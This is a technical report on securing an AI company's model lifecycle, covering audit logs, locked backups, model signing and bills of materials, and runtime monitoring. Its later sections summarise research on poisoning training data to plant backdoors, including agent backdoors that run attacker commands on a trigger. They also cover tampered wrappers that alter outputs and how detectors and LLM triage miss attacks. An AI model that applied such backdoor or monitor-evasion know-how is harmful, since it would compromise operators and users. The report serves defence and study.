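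The keeper of a log could also show different histories to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can evade their audits this way, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that clients pass the fingerprints they receive to several auditors, who compare them. At least one auditor has to be honest. A log is also not tamper-evident unless someone examines it, but auditors can check at random. If they check one fingerprint in ten, an intruder who falsifies 50 has about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice.

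A log still offers some protection if its signing key is stolen. The log's keeper signs each root so that auditors know where it came from and the keeper cannot later disown it. A thief with the key can sign a false root, but cannot make it consistent with a genuine root that an auditor already holds. Haber and Stornetta noted that the links in their scheme constrain dates even without signatures. But the thief can deceive a newcomer who has no earlier root to compare with the false one.

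The difference became a practical matter in December 2026, when the NSA warned that AI-driven discoveries threatened some current encryption. Google and Mozilla then said they were moving away from certificates that rely on P-256, a common elliptic-curve method for digital signatures, according to *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). Nobody has confirmed which methods the discoveries affect. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's list of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, according to Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*.

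Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system. It adds that Certificate Transparency makes it hard for an attacker to use a signing key without detection. This is some evidence that logs help when signatures weaken. The example company should still choose a post-quantum signature method for a new log, because its records may need to remain verifiable for years.

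A wrong clock affects logs and retention locks differently. A tree proves what the log contained when its keeper issued a root, but the times inside the entries are whatever the keeper's clock showed. Laurie and colleagues do not require entries to be in strict date order. An outside record of the root can show the latest date by which an entry existed, for example if a newspaper printed the root on 3 March. A wrong clock can end a retention lock early, because the storage system uses the clock to check whether the end date has passed. If a company runs its own storage, an administrator who sets the clock forward a year might end every lock with less than a year to run, unless the product guards against this. In a cloud service, the supplier controls the clock.

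### Data that was wrong when written

Locks and hashes can't guarantee that data was correct when it was written. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log, and guarantee only that nobody can later hide or modify an entry undetected. If a poisoned customer email gets into the company's training set, the tree will still produce a valid proof that the email hasn't changed. Once an intruder controls the machine that writes the log, new entries may also be false, and only the earlier ones can be trusted.

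*Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes a security architecture for language models in which a learning module adjusts the defences based on an immutable audit log. But attackers' requests are genuine entries in that log, so protecting the entries from later changes does not make them safe to learn from. The threat model also leaves out privileged insiders, the people most able to tamper with a log.

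### How long to keep a locked copy

Locked backups can guarantee a clean copy only if the lock lasts longer than a corruption goes unnoticed. If a company locks each nightly copy for 14 days and discovers a corruption after 30, the copies still locked are those from days 17 to 30, and none of them is clean. An older copy may survive, but companies usually delete expired copies to save money, and an intruder who knows about them will delete them too.

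The retention period therefore has to cover the dwell time, the interval between copies, and the time that staff need to investigate and secure a clean copy. With a dwell time of 30 days, daily copies and a week for the investigation, the company needs 30 + 1 + 7 = 38 days. It cannot know the dwell time in advance, so it has to choose the longest one it wants to be able to recover from. With daily copies and a week for the investigation, a 90-day retention period covers corruption that the company discovers within 82 days.

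The company could cover about a year with 34 copies (14 daily, 8 weekly and 12 monthly) instead of hundreds. The drawback is a worse recovery point, because the older copies are further apart. If corruption goes unnoticed for 30 days, the newest clean copy is a weekly one that may be seven days older than the corruption. Restoring it could lose up to 37 days of work, except for any records staff can recover from later copies and check.

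AWS offers a variable lock that would suit approved models. A user places a hold on a file and chooses a duration, say 60 days, which starts only when someone releases the hold. The company could keep the hold in place while the model is in service. If an intruder released it, the file would still be locked for 60 days, and shortening the duration would not end the lock sooner. AWS suggests this arrangement to provide a recovery window against ransomware.

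### Immutability against the duty to delete

Companies often have to delete data, but they cannot delete data under a lock that nobody can lift. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people the right, in certain cases, to make an organisation erase information about them. The assistant's logs will contain such information, because staff paste customer emails into their questions. NSA and its partners asked for both immutable backups and irretrievable deletion but did not explain how to reconcile them.

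The company can satisfy both requests for most of its files by locking the approved models and keeping checkpoints in ordinary storage, which it empties after training. The logs are harder because the company needs to keep them unaltered and they contain other people's data.

Governance mode is one way to comply with laws that require deletion, because it lets a few people delete locked data. But an intruder who obtained their permission could delete everything else.

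To handle deletion requests for records in locked storage, companies usually encrypt each customer's records with a separate key before writing them, and store the key elsewhere. When a customer asks for deletion, the company destroys every copy of that customer's key. The encrypted records stay in place until the lock ends, but nobody can read them. Whether a regulator accepts this as deletion is a legal question. *Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, 2009) addressed a related problem, copies of personal data in other companies' archives, by proposing data that destroys itself.

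The tamper-evident log can survive such a deletion if the company hashes the encrypted record. The tree stays intact, and the auditor can still confirm that nobody has altered the unreadable entry. Hashing the original text would be a mistake, because someone who suspects that an entry contains a phone number could hash every possible number and look for a match.

Encryption has to hold for as long as the encrypted copies exist, including any that a thief has made. AES, the standard cipher for stored data, will probably hold. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview helped make an attack on AES-128 200 to 800 times faster, as the Russian magazine Хакер reported in *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026). But the attack works on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds, and it needs about 2¹⁰⁵ specially chosen texts with their encrypted forms,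 which nobody can produce once the key is gone. A more likely weakness is the protection of the key itself. If the company encrypts its customer keys with a public-key method of the kind NSA has warned about, a thief who had copied the encrypted keys might recover one after the company has destroyed its own copy.

The method also moves the risk of loss from the records to the keys. An intruder who destroys the keys makes every locked backup useless, which is the loss the locks were meant to prevent. A long lock would protect the keys, but the company could then no longer destroy them on request. A short lock on backup copies of the keys, perhaps 30 days, is a reasonable compromise. It gives the company a month to notice an attack on its keys, but each deletion then takes a month to complete.

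Crosby and Wallach offer an alternative for logs on ordinary storage, which they call safe deletion. The log's keeper removes old entries under a rule agreed in advance and keeps only the hashes above them in the tree. Labels in the tree let an auditor check that the keeper removed nothing the rule protected. In one simulation, keeping only the entries from a single server removed 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree. The method frees no space on storage that only allows additions, so the company would have to wait for any retention lock to end before using it.

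None of these methods removes what a model has learned. If the company trained version 7 on a customer's emails, the weights may still carry traces of them after the company destroys the key to the emails. It could also encrypt each model version with its own key, but destroying that key would make the whole version unusable, even as a backup. A company that expects many deletion requests therefore has a reason to keep personal records out of the training set.

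## Controlled tests of model signing and approval

A tree of hashes can prove that nobody rewrote the company's approval log, but controlling which model the company runs requires a check at the serving machine. The machine should load a model only if a trusted party signed it and an authorised person approved it. Researchers have measured the overhead of such checks and built attacks to see which ones succeed.

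### A governed release, step by step

Suppose the company has finished fine-tuning version 8 of its assistant. The release folder contains several weight files, a configuration file, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. It also contains a template that combines the system prompt with the user's question and a small program that formats the answers.

The release software computes a hash of each file and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing this list rather than each file. With separate signatures, someone could combine the weights of version 8 with the configuration of version 6, and every signature would still be valid. Because each file has its own hash, the software can hash several at once, and users who need only some of the files can check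 only those. The software can also hash the manifest to get a single root hash that identifies the whole release.

The software then signs the manifest. CoSAI wants this done as soon as possible after training, because an insider could otherwise alter the model first and have the altered files signed. It also sees value in a second signature at publication.

The team then records provenance in further signed statements, such as which process and inputs produced the model or what score it reached on a particular test. CoSAI treats each statement as a claim by a named signer. Signing a claim does not make it true, and a company that catches a signer in a false claim can only stop trusting that signer.

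Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each deployment, and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. They also want the log to record who approved the model, what testing took place and how the model should behave. Approval should apply to the root hash, since the name "version 8" could later refer to different files.

Finally, the serving machine hashes the files again just before loading them into memory. It compares the hashes with the manifest, checks the signature, and checks that the signer is trusted under the company's deployment policy. It also looks for an approval of that root hash, and refuses to load the model if any check fails. The table shows what happens after different kinds of interference.

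| What someone does | Result when the serving machine loads the model |
|---|---|
| Edits a weight file | The file's hash differs from the manifest |
| Edits the file and the manifest | The signature does not match the manifest |
| Edits both and signs them with another key | The policy does not list the signer |
| Puts back a signed version that the company has withdrawn | Only the approval check fails |
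| Poisons the data before training | Every check passes |

In the fourth case, the company's signature on version 5 stays valid after the company withdraws that version for a security flaw, so the approval record has to list withdrawals as well as approvals.

A check at loading time also misses changes made to the model while it is running. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend periodically checking served models against their reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. This is much harder during training because the weights keep changing, leaving no fixed hash to compare against.

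None of the experiments below involved human approvers. The case for requiring two people to approve a release still rests on expert advice.

### Why "latest" defeats the checks

Most registries let staff attach labels such as "latest" or "production" to a model version and move them later. If reviewers test and approve the model labelled "production" on Monday and someone moves the label overnight, a serving machine that fetches "production" on Tuesday receives a model that nobody reviewed.

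A signature check alone may not catch an intruder who moves a label to a different model. The company's registry probably contains experimental models that its own software signed, including some that performed badly or lacked safety training. The intruder can put one of these into service without using the signing key. CoSAI correctly writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model, but a distributor could still answer a request for "latest" with an old signed version.

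As with files in locked storage, where a name can also lead to the wrong version, the remedy is for the serving machine to request the root hash that the reviewers approved. It then doesn't need to trust the registry or any cache in between. Caches can be tampered with, as in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and OpenAI, which included swapping a container image (a packaged program with everything it needs to run) in a cache. Someone has to update the hash in the serving machine's settings at every release, but this takes little work and leaves a reviewable record of each change.

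### The open standard for signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains the main open standard for model signing. It released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) set out the format two months later. The format works with model files of any type and size.

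An OMS signature is a separate file distributed with the model, so publishers do not have to repackage anything. It contains a list of the model's files with their hashes and one signature that covers the whole list. The list can include configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as well as weights. Maruseac and colleagues also planned a section for extra fields and were working with CoSAI on adding details such as training data sources and the hardware used. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the list and the signature share one envelope, which avoids the need for two files.

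A publisher can sign a model with an ordinary private key, with a certificate from its own organisation, or without managing a key. The last option uses Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an account with an identity provider. The person checking the model then has to state which account and provider they expect, which stops them from accepting a valid signature from a stranger. However, anyone who takes over the account can sign models.

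Some model catalogues now sign models as part of publication. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing spares publishers a step they might otherwise skip. But a signature made at upload covers only the files as they reached the site, so it would not reveal changes that CoSAI's insider had made earlier.

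The standard defines how to sign and verify models, but not whom a company should trust or what it should do when verification fails. If the company loads models regardless of the result, verification only adds a log entry.

### AIBoMGen: a bill of materials that the developer cannot write

A signed bill of materials is only as reliable as its author. Model makers usually describe their models in model cards, which they write by hand and nobody has to check. Some tools generate a bill from a model's published description, but they copy any mistake or lie in it.

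In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that generates the bill of materials itself. A developer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data). The platform trains the model in an isolated container (a sealed environment for a program), where the developer cannot run code. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software environment, signs the bill and stores everything where only the platform can write. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the bill, or check a single file against its recorded hash.

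This is closer to independent evidence than a model card is, but developers give up a lot of freedom. The prototype accepts only approved workflows, which so far cover classification and regression with the TensorFlow software, so the example company could not use it to fine-tune its assistant. Vandendriessche and colleagues restricted the workflows because a developer who could run any code during training could also falsify the bill. Other projects allow more freedom by training inside protected areas of a processor, but Vandendriessche and colleagues object that this ties users to special hardware, which has had its own security flaws.

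They measured the added time by training for different numbers of epochs. Producing the bill took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231, so it made up about 3% of the shortest job and less than 0.2% of the longest. They judge the extra storage negligible, since the bill grows slightly with the dataset but stays small next to the data and the model.

These were small jobs on one machine with a consumer graphics card. Hashing time grows with file size, so a language model of many gigabytes would take more than 0.4 seconds to hash. Hashing would probably still be a small share of the total time, because the software reads each file once while training processes the data many times.

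The security evidence is weaker than the timing evidence. According to the paper's abstract, the platform reliably detects unauthorised modifications to all artifacts, as one would expect from hashes and signatures. But the security evaluation describes classes of threat and the measures against each, and gives no counts of attacks tried and caught. For changes to finished files, the argument is strong as long as the signing key stays secret. The prototype signs everything with one key, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping such keys in a hardware security module and replacing them regularly.

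The platform relies on containers with few privileges to protect against interference with the training process. An attacker who escapes from a container, or finds a flaw in the platform's interface, could corrupt the process or avoid the bill. The platform raises no alerts about suspicious activity. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave unknown software flaws out of their analysis.

They also state that the platform checks whether a dataset is well formed but not whether its content is poisoned or biased. A well-formed dataset with such content passes, and the bill records its hash accurately. If the company later discovers the poison, it can use the hash to identify which models it trained on that exact dataset. This helps with recovery, but only after the discovery.

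### Files that the signature leaves out

Many people who sign models sign only the weights. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested what an attacker can do with the files around them. A deployed model usually runs inside a wrapper, a program that reads settings from a configuration file, builds the prompt and processes the answer. They planted a hidden condition that depended on the wrapper and the configuration file together, so that neither looked harmful alone. When the condition held, the wrapper altered the model's answer before the user saw it, without any change to the weights.

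The tests covered fifteen models, including open language models, models that also process images, and commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The alterations were deliberately harmless, mostly a visible banner. Without any defence, they appeared in 90% to 100% of outputs, depending on the model. They still appeared in 73% to 82% when signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper and configuration.

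It is not obvious why signing unrelated files would reduce the rate at all. Arif and colleagues report that the hidden condition itself worked every time, and attribute rates below 100% to output formatting, parsing and filtering. The main finding does not depend on the exact figure, since a signature does not protect files it does not cover.

Ordinary quality tests would probably not have caught the change. Accuracy in judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 91.3% with the clean wrapper to 90.8% with the altered one, and the difference was also small on most other tasks. The exception was image captions, where the added text directly lowered the score.

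Signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and configuration, closes this gap. Arif and colleagues argue this from how signatures work and did not test it, which seems reasonable because any edit to a listed file changes its hash. The defence works if the company's policy names the original maker as the signer. In the paper's scenario, a malicious developer republishes a genuine model with altered files around it. That developer could sign the whole bundle with their own key, and a serving machine that accepts any valid signature would load it.

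They also built a runtime check that compares the live wrapper with a trusted hash and logs the result with every answer. The check blocked the altered wrapper, added less than 0.5% to response times and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Because it needs a trusted hash to start from, it supplements signing but cannot replace it.

Full-bundle signing would change how the example company's staff work more than it would change the software. Staff probably edit the system prompt and templates far more often than they retrain the model, and because the manifest covers these files too, each edit would become a release that needs a signature and an approval. The company could reduce the delay with a lighter approval process for text changes, as long as the serving machine still rejects unsigned ones.

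### Malicious files, safer formats and scanners

Some model files can run malicious code as soon as they are loaded. Python's pickle format, long used to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file carries out those instructions, and an attacker can add others that run any program. TensorFlow's Keras files had a similar weakness because a model could contain a custom layer with its own code. AIBoMGen loads such files in a restricted mode, but Vandendriessche and colleagues are unsure that the restriction covers every case and suggest a safer format as a further step.

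Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description of their layout, so there is nothing to execute. This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face has offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation, which maintains one of the most popular tools for building models. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a deployment policy rule. The ban would protect the company even against a publisher with a valid signature, but it covers only the weight file, so a malicious script in the same download could still run.

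A company that cannot avoid files containing code has to rely on scanners that look for suspicious content. Arif and colleagues tested two simple scanners on their wrapper and configuration files. The alteration still appeared in 71% to 80% of outputs after the configuration inspection and in 69% to 78% after the wrapper scan. Each scanner lowered the rate by less than 30 percentage points on every model. The configuration inspector could catch a condition written in readable text, but not one concealed behind a hash. Arif and colleagues also uploaded a working demonstration to Hugging Face, where it triggered no security warning.

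The exact rates are weak evidence because the wrapper scanner's rate is exactly two percentage points below the configuration inspector's on all fifteen models, and the gap between separate measurements would normally vary more. The scanners also read text files, so the results are of little use for judging tools that look for malicious code inside weight files. The company would do better to make the safe format and the signature mandatory and treat scanning as an extra check on incoming models.

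### Poisoned data behind a valid signature

Researchers have experimented most with poisoning before training, the last row of the table above. The early work dealt with a problem that hashes can solve. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied large image datasets that consist of lists of web links. The compilers look at the images once, and everyone who uses the list later downloads them again from the original websites. If a domain name has expired in the meantime, an attacker can buy it and serve different images. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of the dataset LAION-400M this way, or about 40,000 images, at about $60.

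Carlini and colleagues' defence was to publish a hash of each image with its link, so that a downloader can discard any image that has changed. This is the same idea as requesting a model by its hash, but a harmlessly resized image also fails the check. Like a tamper-evident log, the hash cannot help with content that was already bad when the compilers collected it. Carlini and colleagues also considered such a case, in which vandals time their edits to Wikipedia to land just before a periodic snapshot. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

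Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this in the experiments behind the 250-document finding mentioned earlier. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, the largest with 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, which were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared.

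With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. With 100, it did not work reliably. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and the amount of clean text made little difference.

The result also held for fine-tuning, which matters more to the example company. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned ones worked. If the company trains on customer emails, it therefore cannot rely on a large volume of honest emails to offset a few hundred hostile ones.

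*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach the most advanced models to leak data, because the models tested only produced gibberish and the largest was much smaller than those. Souly and colleagues had already left open whether more complex behaviour would need more documents, and whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

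In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues examined both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, some of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, since a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times.

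With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the backdoor survived the clean training. For triggers that can occur in a user's ordinary work, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 13.1% with the smallest. For a rare trigger that the attacker has to insert, it succeeded on 10.5% of prompts with the largest model. The poisoned models almost never misbehaved without the trigger. They also scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest model), so an approver who saw only those scores would have had no reason to reject them.

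Hu and colleagues' poison, at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, was far more text than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. When they reduced it to 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts. They trained only one model at that level, and another with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, a result they attributed to chance. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A similar amount of text therefore reliably produced gibberish in one experiment but only occasionally produced the attacker's command in the other. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the later training, but the comparison suggests that the figure of 250 does not apply to more complicated backdoors. The low success rate is little reassurance, though, because success rose with model size in every setting that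 Hu and colleagues tried.

Filtering the data gives limited protection against poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to plant 1,000 times as much to get the equivalent of 250 documents through, or about 287 million tokens. For a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is still only 0.00029% of the text. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, so it is an illustration and not a forecast. It also leaves out the good text that such a strict filter would remove.

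### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

If the data might be poisoned but the tests look normal, an approver might want to inspect the weights. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on about 800 models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights, all with planted backdoors. It assumed a defender in much the same position as the example company with its downloaded model. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison and can't be sure that a backdoor exists.

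Methods that search for a trigger by optimising the input step by step never found the planted one, though they did find other text that made the model misbehave. A simpler method tried about 24,000 candidate strings and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective.

However, Hughes and colleagues had included the real trigger in the list of candidates. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try each token in the vocabulary individually, but trying every pair from a list of 24,000 means 576 million combinations. Some of the backdoors also responded to a topic or writing style rather than a fixed phrase. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they noticed that poisoned models were often unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which an approver could treat as a warning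 sign.

Better tools might improve these results, but only up to a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a malicious trainer of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can build in a backdoor that no efficient test will find. They gave two main constructions.

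The first method works for any model. The trainer adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the answer only if it does. A tester would have to forge a signature to find such an input, so if forging is infeasible, so is finding a single input on which the model and its clean original differ. The result applies only to outside testing, because someone who inspects the weights may still notice the extra component.

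The second construction also defeats inspection, but for a much narrower kind of model. In a method called random Fourier features, the first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after. The malicious trainer draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, then trains the model as usual. Someone who knows the secret can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Detecting the pattern, even with all the weights and the training data, would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

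Both results are conditional, because nobody has proved that forging signatures or solving the second problem is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues also did not show that the second construction works for language models trained in the usual way. The proof shows that some backdoors can escape every efficient search, but crude ones may still be easy to find, as many in ToxScreen were when the trigger was among the candidates. It concerns a dishonest trainer, who has much more control than an outsider who can only plant documents on the web.

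A clean inspection therefore cannot clear a model from an untrusted source. Approval has to rely more on evidence about how the model was made, including who trained it, on what data and under whose observation. This record must also be more detailed than most bills of materials. In the second construction, the dataset and training code are untampered but the random numbers are not, so a record of only data and code would miss the tampering. Banerjee and Aarne include random seeds, the starting values from which a computer generates such numbers, among the items that a full provenance record might store at every training step. They also warn that storing all this would probably create serious bottlenecks, and that two runs of the same training may not give identical weights, which makes it hard for an auditor to repeat the training and compare the results.

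The example company can document the provenance of its own training set by following ETSI's advice on recording sources and dates. For the original model it downloaded, it can verify the publisher's signature and prefer a publisher that documents its data, but it usually can't check that documentation. Hu and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee clean training data, and consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

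## Controlled tests of real-time monitoring

Signatures and approvals don't protect against poisoning that happened before anyone signed the model, or against an intruder with a valid account, so the example company also has to monitor its systems while they run. Researchers can test monitoring by planting known attacks in ordinary activity and counting how many a detector finds. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 had high reported detection rates, but often on data in which attacks were far more common than they would be in a real company.

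### From a log entry to an automatic stop

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that operators should expect attacks on applications built around language models and prepare to detect them after deployment. It is a position paper without experiments. It covers fourteen categories of threat and lists what to log for each, but leaves out attacks during training. Elastic, a security software company, has a similar list for machines, accounts and networks, which it made by matching its own detection rules to the intrusion of July 2026. Elastic replayed the intrusion with mock data, so its list is a guide to what to record and not a measurement of how well the rules work. For the example company, the two lists suggest records like these:

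| Level | What the company records | What should raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Programs started, files opened, settings changed | A program that processes datasets opens a command shell |
| Identities | Logins, credentials issued, permission checks | A training job's credential is in use from an unfamiliar address |
| Networks | Destinations and amounts of data | A serving machine contacts a site for the first time |
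| Model registry | Uploads, moved labels, failed signature checks | An ordinary user account moves the "production" label |
| Model inputs and outputs | Prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, answers | A retrieved document contains orders addressed to the model |

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an attacker steals the credentials for the registry's API and publishes a model with a dormant backdoor under the label "latest". The application loads this model at its next restart. Besides the signature and hash checks described earlier, Zhang and colleagues recommend an alert whenever an account other than the one used by the release software uploads a model or moves a label.

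The alert gives the company more time to respond, because it can go off as soon as the attacker moves the label, perhaps days before a restart. But if the attacker stole the release software's credentials, the change looks authorised and there is no alert. The company then depends on the signature and hash checks.

A single log record is seldom conclusive. Suppose an engineer's laptop runs an unfamiliar program, the engineer's account requests a production credential ten minutes later, and that credential then reads every checkpoint. Each event could have an innocent explanation, and each is recorded in a different log. To connect the events, the monitoring software needs tables that show which laptop and credentials belong to the engineer.

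A written policy can determine the response to clear-cut alerts, for example by refusing a model whose signature is invalid. Analysts can read the remaining alerts directly, or a language model can sort them first and forward the ones that look serious to analysts.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes an automatic stop for AI agents on Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines. One rehearsed action revokes the agent's credentials, shuts down all its running copies, cuts off its network access and ends its open sessions. Revoking the credentials alone cuts the agent off from other systems, even if its program keeps running, because it can reach them only through checkpoints that require those credentials. An intruder who has already collected other credentials, as the one in July 2026 had, could continue with those. The design also uses Tetragon,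 a tool that monitors programs' requests to the operating system and can kill a process that tries to open a credential file it has no reason to read.

### Ten attacks among a million events

Suppose the company's systems produce 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it catches 9.9 malicious events and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. The analysts therefore receive about 10,010 alerts, of which about one in a thousand is real. At one minute per alert, reading a day's alerts would take 167 hours.

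Catching all ten attacks instead of 9.9 would barely change this ratio. The false-alarm rate matters much more. To limit false alarms to ten a day, the detector could flag at most one harmless event in 100,000.

Joining signals is a cheaper way to get there than building a nearly perfect detector. Suppose the company has several detectors, each with the same 99% and 1% rates, and raises an alert only when all of them flag the event. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

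| Detectors that must agree | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 9 in 10 |

Detectors are independent if a harmless event that sets off one is no more likely than any other harmless event to set off the next. Real detectors seldom are. A late-night software release, for example, produces new programs, unusual logins and heavy traffic all at once. If a fifth of the harmless events that set off one detector also set off the other, two detectors leave 2,000 false alerts a day instead of 100, and only about one alert in 200 is real.

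Requiring agreement between signals also misses attacks that leave a single trace. Practical systems therefore tend to add up evidence about a person or device over time, so one very strong signal or several weak ones can raise an alert.

### Rules, baselines and joined signals

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared these approaches in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The company had 200 people, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log, which produced about 415,000 events a day. Canale planted 26 types of attack, including theft of model weights and unreviewed programs running in production, among harmless activity that resembled them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

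Fixed rules compare each event with known bad patterns. Baselines learn what is normal for each person, device and service, and flag anything new or unusually large. The joined method keeps a risk score between 0 and 1 for each person, device or credential. Each new signal, with weight w, raises the score from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

Two signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession give a risk of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is above the alert level of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours, so if the second signal arrives six hours after the first, the result is 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, too low for an alert. Signals from rules that fire often count for less. In the version Canale recommends, a rule that fires 90 times a day has its signals' weight divided by ten. The most elaborate version also passes 40% of each signal's weight to connected people, devices and credentials, so a signal about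 a laptop also raises the risk for its owner's accounts.

| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on single events | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Rules tuned to the site | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Joined signals | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Joined signals, with weight passed along links | 19 | 71% | 71% |

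The fixed rules find the most attacks but also raise so many false alarms that the attacks are hard to spot. To measure what the links contributed, Canale removed them and kept the signals the same. With at most ten false alarms a day, removing the links cut the share of attacks found from 81% to 62% for attacks that crossed several layers of the infrastructure, but only from 66% to 63% for attacks within one layer. Linking signals therefore helps mostly when an attack leaves traces in several layers.

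Rules often miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Canale's tuned rules found 22% of attacks from ten types written after the tuning, compared with 85% of attacks from the earlier types. The linked method's detection rate fell from 97% to 30% because it takes its signals from the same rules.

Baselines miss attacks that look like ordinary business. When the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, newness became a weak sign of an attack, and the joined method's detection of new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. No method that kept within an alert budget detected bulk copying that was visible in only one log. Canale then added a baseline for each user, table and hour of the day, which detected 29 of 39 such cases with no extra false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts about the nightly backups. The example company would need a baseline like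 Canale's to detect someone copying every checkpoint at three in the morning.

The simulation makes detection easier because every layer keeps complete logs, a company of 200 people faces about 35 attacks a day, and the attacks do not adapt to the rules and baselines. With ten times as many people and events, the share of attacks that one pipeline found within the alert budget fell from 62% to 32%.

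Real logs gave much worse results. On login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods detected red-team activity only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day. Those records come from a single source, so there was little to join. On recordings from one machine in a DARPA exercise, the linked method detected all three labelled attacks 140 seconds after their first event, but with 109 false alarms a day. Detection cost less than $0.0003 per million events, so computing cost was not the obstacle.

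### Language models that sort alerts

A language model can read an alert, look up related records and close the alert if it seems harmless. In Canale's simulation, Google's Gemini models cut the joined method's false alarms from 32.7 a day to about 3. But they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the joined method had found, so those attacks never reached an analyst. Each alert took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds to sort and cost $0.0008 to $0.009.

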